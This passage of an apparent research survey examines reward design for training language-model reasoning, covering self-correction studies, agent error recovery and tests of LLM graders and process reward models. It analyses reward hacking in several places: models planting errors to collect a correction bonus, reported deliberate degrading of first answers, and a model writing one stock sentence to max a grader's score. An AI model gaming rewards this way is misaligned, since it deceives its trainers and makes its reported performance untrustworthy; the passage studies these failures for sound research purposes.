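Many clinical guidelines set out a branching sequence of decisions, with facts for a doctor to check and what follows from each. For example, a doctor might check whether a patient is pregnant and then check kidney function before choosing a drug. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) uses a method called GuIDER to turn guidelines into a reward for the steps of a trace. GuIDER compares the trace with several candidate sequences and combines the results, giving more weight to candidates with higher scores.

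GuIDER uses several candidate paths because more than one path through a guideline may suit a case, which the paper calls "path multiplicity". A trace can also follow a plausible path and still reach the wrong answer, which the paper calls a "path–answer gap", so GuIDER gives credit for the path only when the answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues restricted credit for evidence in the same way, and their agent got much worse without the restriction. The drawback is that a model gets no credit for following the guideline carefully if it then misreads one laboratory value and answers incorrectly.

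*FaithMed* (2026) follows the stages of evidence-based medicine instead of a particular guideline. Its judge scores the first step on how well it frames the question (Ask), each search on what it looks for (Acquire), and later steps on how they evaluate and use the evidence found (Appraise and Apply). The judge also scores the final answer for a last review (Assess). *FaithMed* compares each step with others that had similar evidence available, so a good search isn't at a disadvantage just because an earlier one failed.

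These criteria apply to any medical question, so using them takes less work than writing a rubric for each case. But a judge using them can't check whether the model has considered a specific alternative, such as ketotifen, unless the evidence the model finds mentions the drug or the judge happens to know about it.

### Drawing out knowledge and supplying it

A reward scores the model's answer without showing it a better one. If an expert's rubric gives five points for mentioning a dangerous drug interaction and none of the sampled answers mentions it, they all score the same on that criterion, so it has no effect on the update. Reinforcement learning can realistically raise a fact's chance of appearing from 5% to 90%, but it can't realistically teach a fact that never appears in the model's answers.

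*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds this limit into its reward. It rewards the model for covering facts that the original model already expressed correctly, and does not search for evidence during training. This should discourage guessing beyond what the model knows, but it also gives the model little reward for learning anything else. The Binary RAR model's unchanged accuracy when forced to guess is consistent with the same limit.

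Search agents are the best counterexample, because an agent that has learned to keep searching can find out where an architect studied without already knowing. The evidence reward improved accuracy partly by making agents search more, so a reward can teach a model to find facts it lacks. In subjects without a good source to search, fine-tuning on expert examples seems the more direct way to add knowledge, and it raised the Knowledge Index more than reinforcement learning did.

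Search is less useful when the model has chosen the wrong framework, because the model may not know what to look for. In the earlier spacecraft example, a model that adds the two speeds could cite reliable sources for both speeds and for the rule that closing speeds add. The answer would pass a citation check and still be wrong. A rubric that requires relativity would catch the mistake, but only if the rubric's author had expected it.

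## Training experiments: rewarding recovery from errors

A model that starts with the wrong framework can still reach the right answer if it notices in time. The simplest way to encourage this is to ask the model to check its own work, which needs no training. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the models of the time. Each model answered a question, then reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds, with no outside information about whether it was right. The table gives accuracy on CommonsenseQA and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

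| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning.

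Earlier studies that reported large gains from self-correction had used the answer key to stop the review as soon as the model was right. Under this rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA. Random guessing could produce most of that gain. Each question has five options, so after a wrong answer, two different random guesses among the remaining four would find the right one half the time, raising accuracy to 87.9%.

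Checking also takes extra computation, which a developer could use for fresh attempts instead. When Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to GSM8K, accuracy reached 83.0% after nine responses, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote over nine independent responses.

### Reasoning models are better at finding mistakes

Reasoning models have since improved on the skill these older models lacked. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, used BIG-Bench Mistake, a test that requires a model to find the first wrong step in a piece of reasoning.

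| Model | Matching brackets | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Tracking objects | Sorting words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.1% | 40.7% | 44.0% | 62.3% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, instruct | 15.2% | 57.2% | 76.0% | 82.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 38.1% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 50.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 88.7% | 82.7% | 91.0% | 92.0% | 64.3% |

The two Qwen3 models are the same size, and the thinking version did far better on three of the five tasks. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored below GPT-4 on logical deduction and word sorting, so the improvement isn't universal. The test also uses reasoning that the tested model didn't write, and a model may have more trouble spotting its own mistakes.

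### Teaching correction with SCoRe

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoRe, an early method for training self-correction that predates today's reasoning models. The model attempts a problem, is told that there might be an error, and tries again. The instruction is the same whether or not the first attempt was right.

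The researchers first tried imitation. In one method, STaR, they fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on cases where it had corrected itself successfully. In another, Pair-SFT, they paired each wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem. The last two columns of the table are shares of all problems.

| Training, tested on MATH-500 | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
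|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, plus examples with both attempts right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, plus examples with both attempts right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Every STaR training example began with a wrong answer, which may be why the trained model changed even more right answers to wrong ones than it had before training. Adding examples in which both attempts were right taught the model to keep its first answer. When the Pair-SFT model was trained with such examples, it never corrected a wrong answer.

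Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. First, the errors in the training data differ from the model's own. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old first attempts but worse at correcting its current ones. Second, models easily learn to repeat their first answer. This also happened with ordinary reinforcement learning, even when only the second attempt was rewarded. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them didn't grow, because a model can earn the full reward by getting the first attempt right and copying it.

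SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In stage one, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model can't gain much by improving its first attempt, so it has to learn to write a better second one. In stage two, each correct attempt earns a reward of 1, and the second also earns a bonus for improving on the first.

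Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 percentage points, from a loss of 11.2 points on the second attempt to a gain of 4.4. Based on the figures in the table, 14.4 of the 15.6 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. Corrections mattered more on HumanEval, a coding test, where the share of problems that Gemini 1.0 Pro fixed on its second attempt rose from 7.9% to 15.2%. The test has only 164 problems, so the difference is about a dozen problems.

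Unlike debate, the method also outperforms a majority vote over independent attempts when both use the same number of solutions. With 32 solutions per problem, the majority vote raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using 16 as first attempts and 16 as corrections raised it by 10.5 points.

### When planting an error pays

A reward for fixing problems can encourage a model to create them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns a reward for each mess it cleans up and so may make messes on purpose.

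SCoRe's second stage seems to have this problem. Let r1 and r2 be 1 if the first and second attempts are right and 0 if they are wrong. The two attempts together earn

r1 + r2 + α(r2 − r1),

where α sets the size of the bonus. Two right attempts earn 2. A wrong attempt followed by a right one earns 1 + α, so planting an error pays once α is greater than 1. Kumar and colleagues used α = 10.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for the first | Reward for the second | Total |
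|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model can gain from planting errors even if it often fails to fix them. If it fixes a planted error with probability s, its average reward is 11s, which is more than 2 when s is above about 18%.

SCoRe avoids this by crediting each attempt only with its own reward, as described in an appendix. The first attempt therefore earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and never receives any of the bonus. More generally, suppose the first attempt also received a fraction γ of the second attempt's reward. A right first attempt followed by another right one would earn 1 + γ, and a planted error followed by a right answer would earn γ(1 + α). Planting an error would earn more only if γα were greater than 1, which can't happen in SCoRe because γ is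 0.

The penalty for departing from the original model also discourages the model from planting errors to correct later. The results show no sign of such planting, since first-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

Because the two attempts are credited separately, the bonus has the same effect on average as multiplying the second attempt's reward by 11. After a right first attempt, the second earns 1 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong. After a wrong first attempt, it earns 11 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The difference is 11 in both cases, so keeping a right answer gives the same advantage as repairing a wrong one. Removing the bonus cut the gain between attempts from 4.4 percentage points to 2.6, a difference of nine problems out of 500.

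Using the same formula in GRPO could remove this protection, because GRPO normally gives every token in a trace the same credit. With α = 10, the tokens of a planted error would get credit for the reward of 11. One fix is to add a bonus of α for a right first attempt too. The total reward becomes r1 + (1 + α)r2, so two right attempts earn 2 + α, more than the 1 + α for a planted error.

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) describes training models with a reward for correcting a flawed first answer after a challenge, and reports that models had previously degraded their first answers on purpose in the same codebase. In the paper's final experiments, first-answer accuracy rose in every version, including one without the reward. This is evidence against models planting errors on a large scale, but a few planted errors could go unnoticed while accuracy rises for other reasons.

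In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an agent that earned separate points for good behavior learned to collect them while its accuracy fell. The proposed fix, a common defense against reward hacking, is to reward good behavior only when the answer is correct. But a model could still earn points by planting an error and then repairing it, because its final answer would be correct.

### Paying only for the final answer

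Rewarding only the final answer removes the incentive to make deliberate errors and then correct them. A trace that reaches the right answer gets a reward of 1 whether or not it contains a corrected error, and a deliberate error can only lower the expected reward because the correction might fail.

The drawback is that the step that fixed a mistake gets no more credit than the mistake itself. Ordinary training may also raise accuracy without improving error correction, as Kumar and colleagues found.

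For many uses, recovery from errors hardly matters. A version of Gemini trained for a single attempt got 61.8% of MATH-500 right on its first try, only 2.6 points below the SCoRe-trained model's second try. Someone who wants one answer to a short question has little reason to prefer a corrected answer to one that was right the first time. Recovery matters more on problems that the model usually gets wrong at first, and on long tasks where some mistake is almost certain.

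### Inserting an error and watching the repair

Counting corrections is a poor way to measure recovery because a model that makes more errors has more chances to correct them. Suppose one model makes an error in 10% of its traces and corrects 60% of them, while another makes an error in 40% and corrects 30%. Per hundred traces, the second model makes twice as many corrections (12 against 6) but leaves seven times as many errors uncorrected (28 against 4). This may help explain why self-correction's Lift falls in larger models.

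Researchers can separate the two by inserting the same error into every model's work. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, puts a mistake, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when it is the user's).

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Reasoning models had either a small blind spot or a negative one, where the model recovered from its own errors more often than from the user's.

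The models were evidently able to fix many of the mistakes. When Tsui added "Wait" after the error, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%. Qwen3-14B's accuracy with thinking mode off rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with thinking on. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, since typical examples for non-reasoning models contain no words like "wait" or "hold on". Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, nearly all of them non-mathematical, reduced its blind spot on mathematical errors by about three-quarters.

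A model can have a small blind spot and still recover from few errors. On the hardest of the three datasets, the fine-tuned Llama model had a blind spot of 21%, but it recovered from only 23% of its own errors and 30% of the user's. And because every item contains a mistake, the test can't penalize a model that would also change right answers, which was the main problem with the 2023 models.

Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Tsui treats these rates as a lower bound on the share of errors the models could have caught, and warns against using the 64.5% figure to estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

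Von Recum and colleagues tested whether reasoning models recover when a trace is altered partway through. They took correct traces from nine open reasoning models, changed the text at one of five points and had the same model continue each altered trace eight times. The changes included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a harmless paraphrase. They counted the model as robust on an altered trace if at least five of the eight continuations ended in the right answer.

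Most models recovered nearly every time. Recovery was less reliable in small models and when the disruption came early in the trace. Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions made some traces more than three times as long. The researchers kept only problems that all nine models could solve, so the results are weak evidence about recovery on problems at the limit of a model's ability.

Paraphrasing the reasoning lowered accuracy even though the content stayed the same. The paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check", which von Recum and colleagues see as central to recovery. The low Lift of expressed doubt doesn't rule this out, since models may just express more doubt on harder questions. Inserting the same disruption whatever the model's state avoids that problem. However, the paraphrase changed the style of the whole trace, so the loss of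 doubt may not be the only cause of the lower accuracy.

A right final answer doesn't prove that the model noticed the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three responses to an altered step. Suppose someone with 5 apples buys 3 more, but the altered step has her buying 7, for a total of 12. The model may continue with 12, point out the mistake, or write 8 without mentioning the mistake. Scoring the final answer treats the last two alike, while a reward for visible correction would give no credit to a model that wrote 8 without comment. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) adds another kind of inserted flaw, a false equation attributed in the trace to the problem's author.

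### Most re-checking confirms the first answer

Reasoning models often continue reasoning after they have found an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what the extra reasoning achieves, using 3,427 traces from each of eight models. They used a language model to mark every point where a trace arrived at a possible answer, then compared each answer with the next.

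More than 90% of these re-checks left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The models re-checked more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the same behavior, including re-checks after the model has given the correct answer.

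The 2% figure understates how useful re-checking is, because most first answers were already right. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it used 30% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Further work would therefore have corrected about a fifth of the 19% of problems that were wrong at that point. The study also starts counting at the first complete answer, so it treats earlier recoveries, such as noticing a miscount before reaching a total, as part of the first attempt.

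Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In the smaller model, first answers improved by 7.7 points and the contribution of re-checking grew by 0.1 points. In the larger model, first answers improved by 4.6 points and the contribution of re-checking grew by 0.3. Rewarding correct answers evidently did little to make late corrections more effective.

Training models to imitate successful corrections didn't help either. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on traces for the same problems, varying the share of traces that contained a successful correction from 0% to 100%. The chance that a model would follow a wrong answer with a right one stayed at around 5% for Llama and 4% for Qwen.

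This seems to contradict Tsui's result, in which a few thousand traces greatly reduced the blind spot. The likely explanation is that all of Kang and colleagues' examples contained re-checking, even if it only confirmed the answer. Examples can teach a model to re-check its work, but adding more successful corrections doesn't seem to make it better at finding errors. Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiment is consistent with this, since examples with wrong answers worked just as well.

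### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

If a model can't tell whether its answer is right, training could directly reward it for judging that accurately. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* for mathematical proofs, which have no final number to check. They found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one response tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

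The verifier is a language model trained on experts' grades. It gives 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with minor gaps and 0 to one with a fatal error. It could learn to predict a low grade while listing problems that don't exist, so a third model, the meta-verifier, checks whether the listed problems are real.

The proof writer then grades its own proof on the same scale. Its reward, if the format is right, is

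0.76 × (proof's grade) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-grade) × (quality of its analysis).

The accuracy of the self-grade is 1 minus the absolute difference between it and the verifier's grade. The meta-verifier scores the analysis, and the table shows the case where the analysis gets full marks.

| Verifier's grade | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
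| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model gets some reward for admitting a flaw in its proof, but much more for repairing the flaw before submitting. It can't increase its expected reward by planting a flaw. If a proof has probability p of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0, submitting it with a self-grade of 0 has an expected reward of 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p) = 0.24 + 0.52p, which is at least the 0.24 for a deliberate failure. Errors in earlier drafts add no reward either, because the reward depends only on the finished proof and its self-assessment.

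This reward trains the model to judge whether its proof is more likely right than wrong, whereas the confidence rewards described earlier train it to state a probability. If the proof has probability p of being correct, a self-grade of 1 has an expected reward of p, and a self-grade of 0 has an expected reward of 0.24 + 0.52p. The first is higher whenever p is above 0.5, so to maximize its reward, a model that is 55% sure of its proof should give the same grade as one that is 95% sure.

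The trained model could improve its proofs by repeatedly reading its own assessment and revising. On problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, average proof quality rose substantially when the limit on rounds of revision increased from one to eight. The proof that the model graded highest out of 32 also scored well above the average. In both tests, the final verifier scored the proofs, and the model had been trained to satisfy versions of that verifier, so some of the gain could reflect errors that both of them miss.

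Human experts graded the competition results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. These results came from a much larger search, which started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 assessments of each proof, and ran for up to 16 rounds. They show that self-checking can support very strong mathematics when computation is plentiful. But the main experiments don't compare the model with a copy trained without the self-assessment term, so they don't show how much that term contributed.

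### Recovery in long agent tasks

Agents that use tools over many steps have more chances to make errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks of this kind and found errors in 79% of runs on one and 96% on the other. The agent later recovered from 18.7% of its erroneous steps and corrected every error in only 14.2% of the runs that contained any. The paper's method adds examples of successful recovery to reinforcement learning.

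Those rates depend on GPT-5.6 Terra's ability to spot the errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes 2,518 human-annotated runs. The best of six frontier-model judges found the first mistake in these runs less than a third of the time. Rewarding individual repairs would be difficult for the same reason.

CUA-Recovery, a benchmark for agents that operate desktop software, avoids some of this by starting each agent in one of 2,250 states that the researchers have verified to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that agents recognized that something was wrong at most 44% of the time.

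*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, also provides training examples. Each starts from an agent's own failure, keeps the history of what went wrong, and ends with a recovery that a program has confirmed. Using real failures addresses the mismatch that Kumar and colleagues found with imitation. Among 619 failures in the benchmark, 57.3% began with a mistake in planning or perception, so an agent that has only practiced undoing a wrong click would be poorly prepared for most of them.

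A model solving a math problem can fix a wrong answer by rewriting it, but an agent may also have to undo its actions. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) points out that changing a decision in the text doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. For example, if an agent deletes the wrong file, explaining the mistake doesn't restore the file.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles recovery outside the model. It saves matching checkpoints of the agent's context and its controlled environment, so the agent can return to an earlier state with a record of what it tried. The paper reports higher success rates than the methods it was compared with. Restoring a checkpoint can't undo a sent email, so for some actions a reward has to favor checking before acting over repairing afterward.

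## Tests of the graders: whether judged reasoning can serve as a reward

Rewards for evidence, domain knowledge and individual reasoning steps usually depend on an LLM judge or another trained grader, because no short program can check them. Researchers often test a grader by measuring how well it agrees with human labels, but a grader accurate enough for a study can still work poorly as a reward.

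Suppose a model checks its result in 20% of its traces, and a grader rewards 90% of the traces with a check and mistakenly rewards 10% of those without one. Out of 100 traces, the grader rewards 18 of the 20 with a check and 8 of the 80 without. So 8 of the 26 rewarded traces, or about 31%, contain no check, even before the model learns to exploit the grader's errors.

A researcher who knows the grader's two error rates can calculate the true rate from the 26% of traces it flags: (26 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 20%. An optimizer makes no such correction and reinforces every trace the grader flags.

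If the false alarms are random, training still favors checking, because a trace with a check earns 0.9 on average and one without earns 0.1. Training can go wrong when the false alarms share a feature that the model can reproduce. Suppose all eight false alarms contain the sentence "I have verified each step", and the grader accepts any trace with that sentence. Writing it earns 1, more than the average of 0.9 for actually checking. The grader is right about 90 of the original 100 traces, but a model that learns to write the sentence every time can earn the full reward without checking anything.

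### Can graders find the wrong step?

A process reward model is a grader trained to score each step of a solution. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels on steps in solutions to math problems. Human labels are expensive, so later researchers often generated labels automatically, for example by having a model continue from a given step several times and counting how often it reached the right answer.

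Such labels measure whether a step can lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. In the lucky trace from the first section, such a label would mark the second miscount as good, because it cancels the first and makes a total of 41 possible again. Automatic labels can also be too noisy to locate errors. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a grader trained on pseudo-labels did very badly at finding the first wrong step.

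The usual test of that skill is ProcessBench, in which a grader must name the first wrong step or say that the whole solution is correct. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians labeled all 1,860 steps. The scores below are the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on faulty ones, so a grader that approves everything scores 0.

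| Grader | Finding the first error | Judging every step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 85.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 83.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 37.3 | 35.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.5 | 18.4 |

The Qwen process reward model had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and Llama had scored 58.0, so a good result on easier solutions is weak evidence of how well a grader will judge harder ones. The weakest graders approved nearly every step, so using one as a reward would give almost all reasoning a similar score.

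The three frontier models judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly, which Pandit and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. This is a low standard, because a model that approved all its own steps would be right about exactly the share that were correct, without finding a single error.

Newer judges haven't clearly improved on GPT-5 at this task. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) repeated the step-by-step test with GPT-5.4 in *Reasoning Jury* and got 85.3. With their own more detailed prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. Opus 4.6 was usually right when it flagged a step as faulty, but it missed more than a third of the faulty steps.

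They also point out that providers' terms generally forbid the use of frontier models as graders in training. Their alternative is a jury, in which three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120B list faults independently and then reconcile their lists. The jury beat Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points, at 8% to 16% of the cost of Opus. (That comparison leaves out GPT-5.4, the best single judge.)

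A stricter grader makes the opposite mistake. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested graders on 21 proofs, ten of them invalid. A judge that read each proof as a whole caught eight of the invalid proofs. An agent that checked every step caught all ten but failed to verify three valid proofs, because the underlying model lacked knowledge of the field's conventions. A model trained on that agent's grades would lose reward for using shortcuts that specialists accept.

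Graders may be even weaker at judging evidence. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a test in which LLM judges scored below 55% accuracy and did worst at verifying evidence.

### Training a model against a process reward model

All these tests use fixed solutions. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) instead trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a process reward model's score as the only reward. They used ordinary GRPO on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

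With the first grader, Skywork-1.5B, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With the second, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step".

The second result follows from how this grader works. It checks for errors, and the researchers used the score of the worst step as the reward, so a trace with no mathematics has no wrong step to lower its reward. In a separate test, removing the question lowered this grader's score by only 0.07 on average, so the score seems to depend little on whether a solution answers the question.

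Tiwari and colleagues then reworded the Skywork-trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after rewording. Style therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% survived rewording, but the model's accuracy was so low that this part of the gain can hardly represent sound reasoning either.

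The rewording test also shows why checks on fixed solutions can mislead. When the researchers reworded ordinary solutions, the 7-billion-parameter Skywork grader's score fell by only 0.02, which suggests that style barely affects it. But when they reworded solutions from a model trained against the smaller Skywork grader, that grader's score fell by 0.17. The difference in size may explain some of the gap, but training also rewards any wording that raises the grader's score.

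The experiment is a harsh test because a model this small can solve almost no AIME problems, so a reward for correct answers would have taught it little too. On problems within its reach, the model might have raised its score more easily by reasoning better. However, the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites several reports of milder versions of the same problem, in which models added correct but unnecessary steps, or used very few, to raise their scores from a reward model.

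### Correcting a judge's bias

One response is to measure a judge's errors and tell it about them. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade steps from PRM800K as sound or unsound and compared its verdicts with the human labels. The model was too strict overall, especially late in a solution. In the last fifth of each trace, it approved 59.9% of steps, while people approved 92.1%. A reward with this bias would probably teach a model to stop early.

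LUCID summarizes the judge's bias in plain words, including how far the judge underrates steps overall and which kinds it underrates most. It then adds the summary to the judge's instructions and has the judge grade new steps.

| GPT-5-mini on 1,000 new steps | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between share approved and share sound | 7.8 points | 0.9 points |
| Accuracy | 79.0% | 85.7% |
| Accuracy with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps | 57.1% | 58.3% |

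The large improvement in the first two rows is weak evidence of a better judge, because people had labeled 91.6% of these steps sound. A judge that approved 91.6% of steps at random would have no gap at all, and its accuracy would be 0.916² + 0.084² = 84.6%, almost as high as LUCID's. The third row removes the advantage that comes from this imbalance, and there the judge was barely better than chance both before and after the correction. Murugaboopathy and colleagues say that the feedback changes how strict the judge is without making it better at telling sound steps from unsound ones.

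Correcting the ratings is still useful for estimating how much of a large collection of reasoning is sound, because errors in both directions can cancel out. It helps GRPO much less, because adding the same amount to every score in a group doesn't change the training updates. GRPO needs better traces to score higher than worse ones. Murugaboopathy and colleagues didn't train a model on the corrected ratings, and they warn that treating such ratings as expert judgment in reinforcement learning risks reward hacking.

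### A judge that reports probabilities

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did train a model with their judge. The judge is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with an added output layer that chooses between "correct" and "incorrect" and gives a probability for each. It never sees the answer key. Making it calibrated takes two steps:

- The judge answers with the two options in each order, and the system averages the results, because models tend to favor one position.
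- A formula with two adjustable numbers converts the average into the final probability. The researchers fitted the numbers to 1,024 labeled answers from four other models and then froze them. With the fitted values, a raw 80% becomes about 71%.

(The abstract mentions about a hundred labels, which was enough in some of the tests on fixed data. The training runs used the full 1,024.)

They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics for 100 steps with this reward and with several others. One control used the original Qwen judge with the same prompt and two steps, but took its probabilities directly from the next token. Another gave rewards at random.

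| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Original judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge did as well as the answer key. Its lead over the original judge was within the noise, so the experiment doesn't show that calibrating the judge improved the model.

Calibration remained good as the model changed. Over the 25,600 answers sampled in training, the expected calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the original judge. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy and did not drift upward relative to it, as it would have if the model had been learning to fool the judge.

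The judge's probabilities were less accurate on hard problems. When the researchers trained only on the 1,758 problems that the model usually failed, the judge's average probability was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were right. A lower share of right answers can cause this gap by itself. In the set used to fit the formula, 36% of the answers were right. If the judge's evidence were equally strong in both sets, an answer it put at 50% would be right only about 27% of the time on the hard problems. By the same reasoning, the judge's probabilities should be slightly too low on the full training set, where the model was right more often, and they were.

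Developers would most like a substitute for the answer key when training on hard problems. The reward used there combined the judge's probability with some credit for correct early steps. It averaged 0.73 for right answers and 0.41 for wrong ones. The model trained with this reward reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the answer key alone and 75.7% for the answer key plus credit for early steps. None of these differences is significant.

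The judge seems able to locate real mistakes. The researchers took 800 failed solutions and had the model restart each one just before the step the judge flagged, and again just after it. Restarts from before the flagged step succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for restarts from after it. For randomly chosen steps, the rates were 9.1% before and 9.7% after.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a short run with one small model, one subject and one random seed, and the researchers' own company built the judge. The judge was about 15 times the size of the model being trained, and a frontier developer has no judge that much stronger than its best model. On code, only 74% of the answers the judge scored above 90% were right, because it read the programs without running them.

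### The case for scoring only the answer

According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned reward models for R1's reasoning because of the resources they require and the risk of reward hacking, and the results above support both reasons. In the hard-problem run, having the judge answer both questions about every solution raised the time per training step from about 4 minutes to 13.5. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also rates outcome rewards as the most resistant to hacking, because they are based on known answers.

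Outcome rewards also encourage useful habits that nobody specified. The Llama model in the Countdown experiment backtracked and checked its work more as it trained, although only its final answers were rewarded. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, the average solution from the model trained on the answer key grew from 837 to 1,049 tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. A 0/1 reward for the final answer will tend to reinforce any reasoning habit that leads to more right answers. Adding a separate reward for a habit that doesn't improve answers puts training effort into something that may only look good to a judge.

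This is a strong argument against rewarding self-correction as such, at least in mathematics and code. Even there it is incomplete, because Kang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely increased what late corrections contributed. The argument is also weaker in fields such as law, where few answers are possible and a wrong principle often gives the right verdict.

The argument doesn't apply to calibration, since a 0/1 reward doesn't depend on stated confidence. A developer who distrusts judges can still reward calibration with the Brier score, which requires only an answer checker.

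Where a checker exists, a judge seems safest when used alongside it. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on different mixtures of rewards for the steps and the final answer. Rewarding only the steps led to reasoning that was plausible line by line but contradicted itself overall, and adding a reward for the final answer reduced the worst errors. GPT-4o labeled the errors, so this comparison also depends on a judge. For proofs, reports and most advice, no simple checker exists, so a developer has to choose between a fallible grader and no reward.

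### Leaving the reasoning unscored

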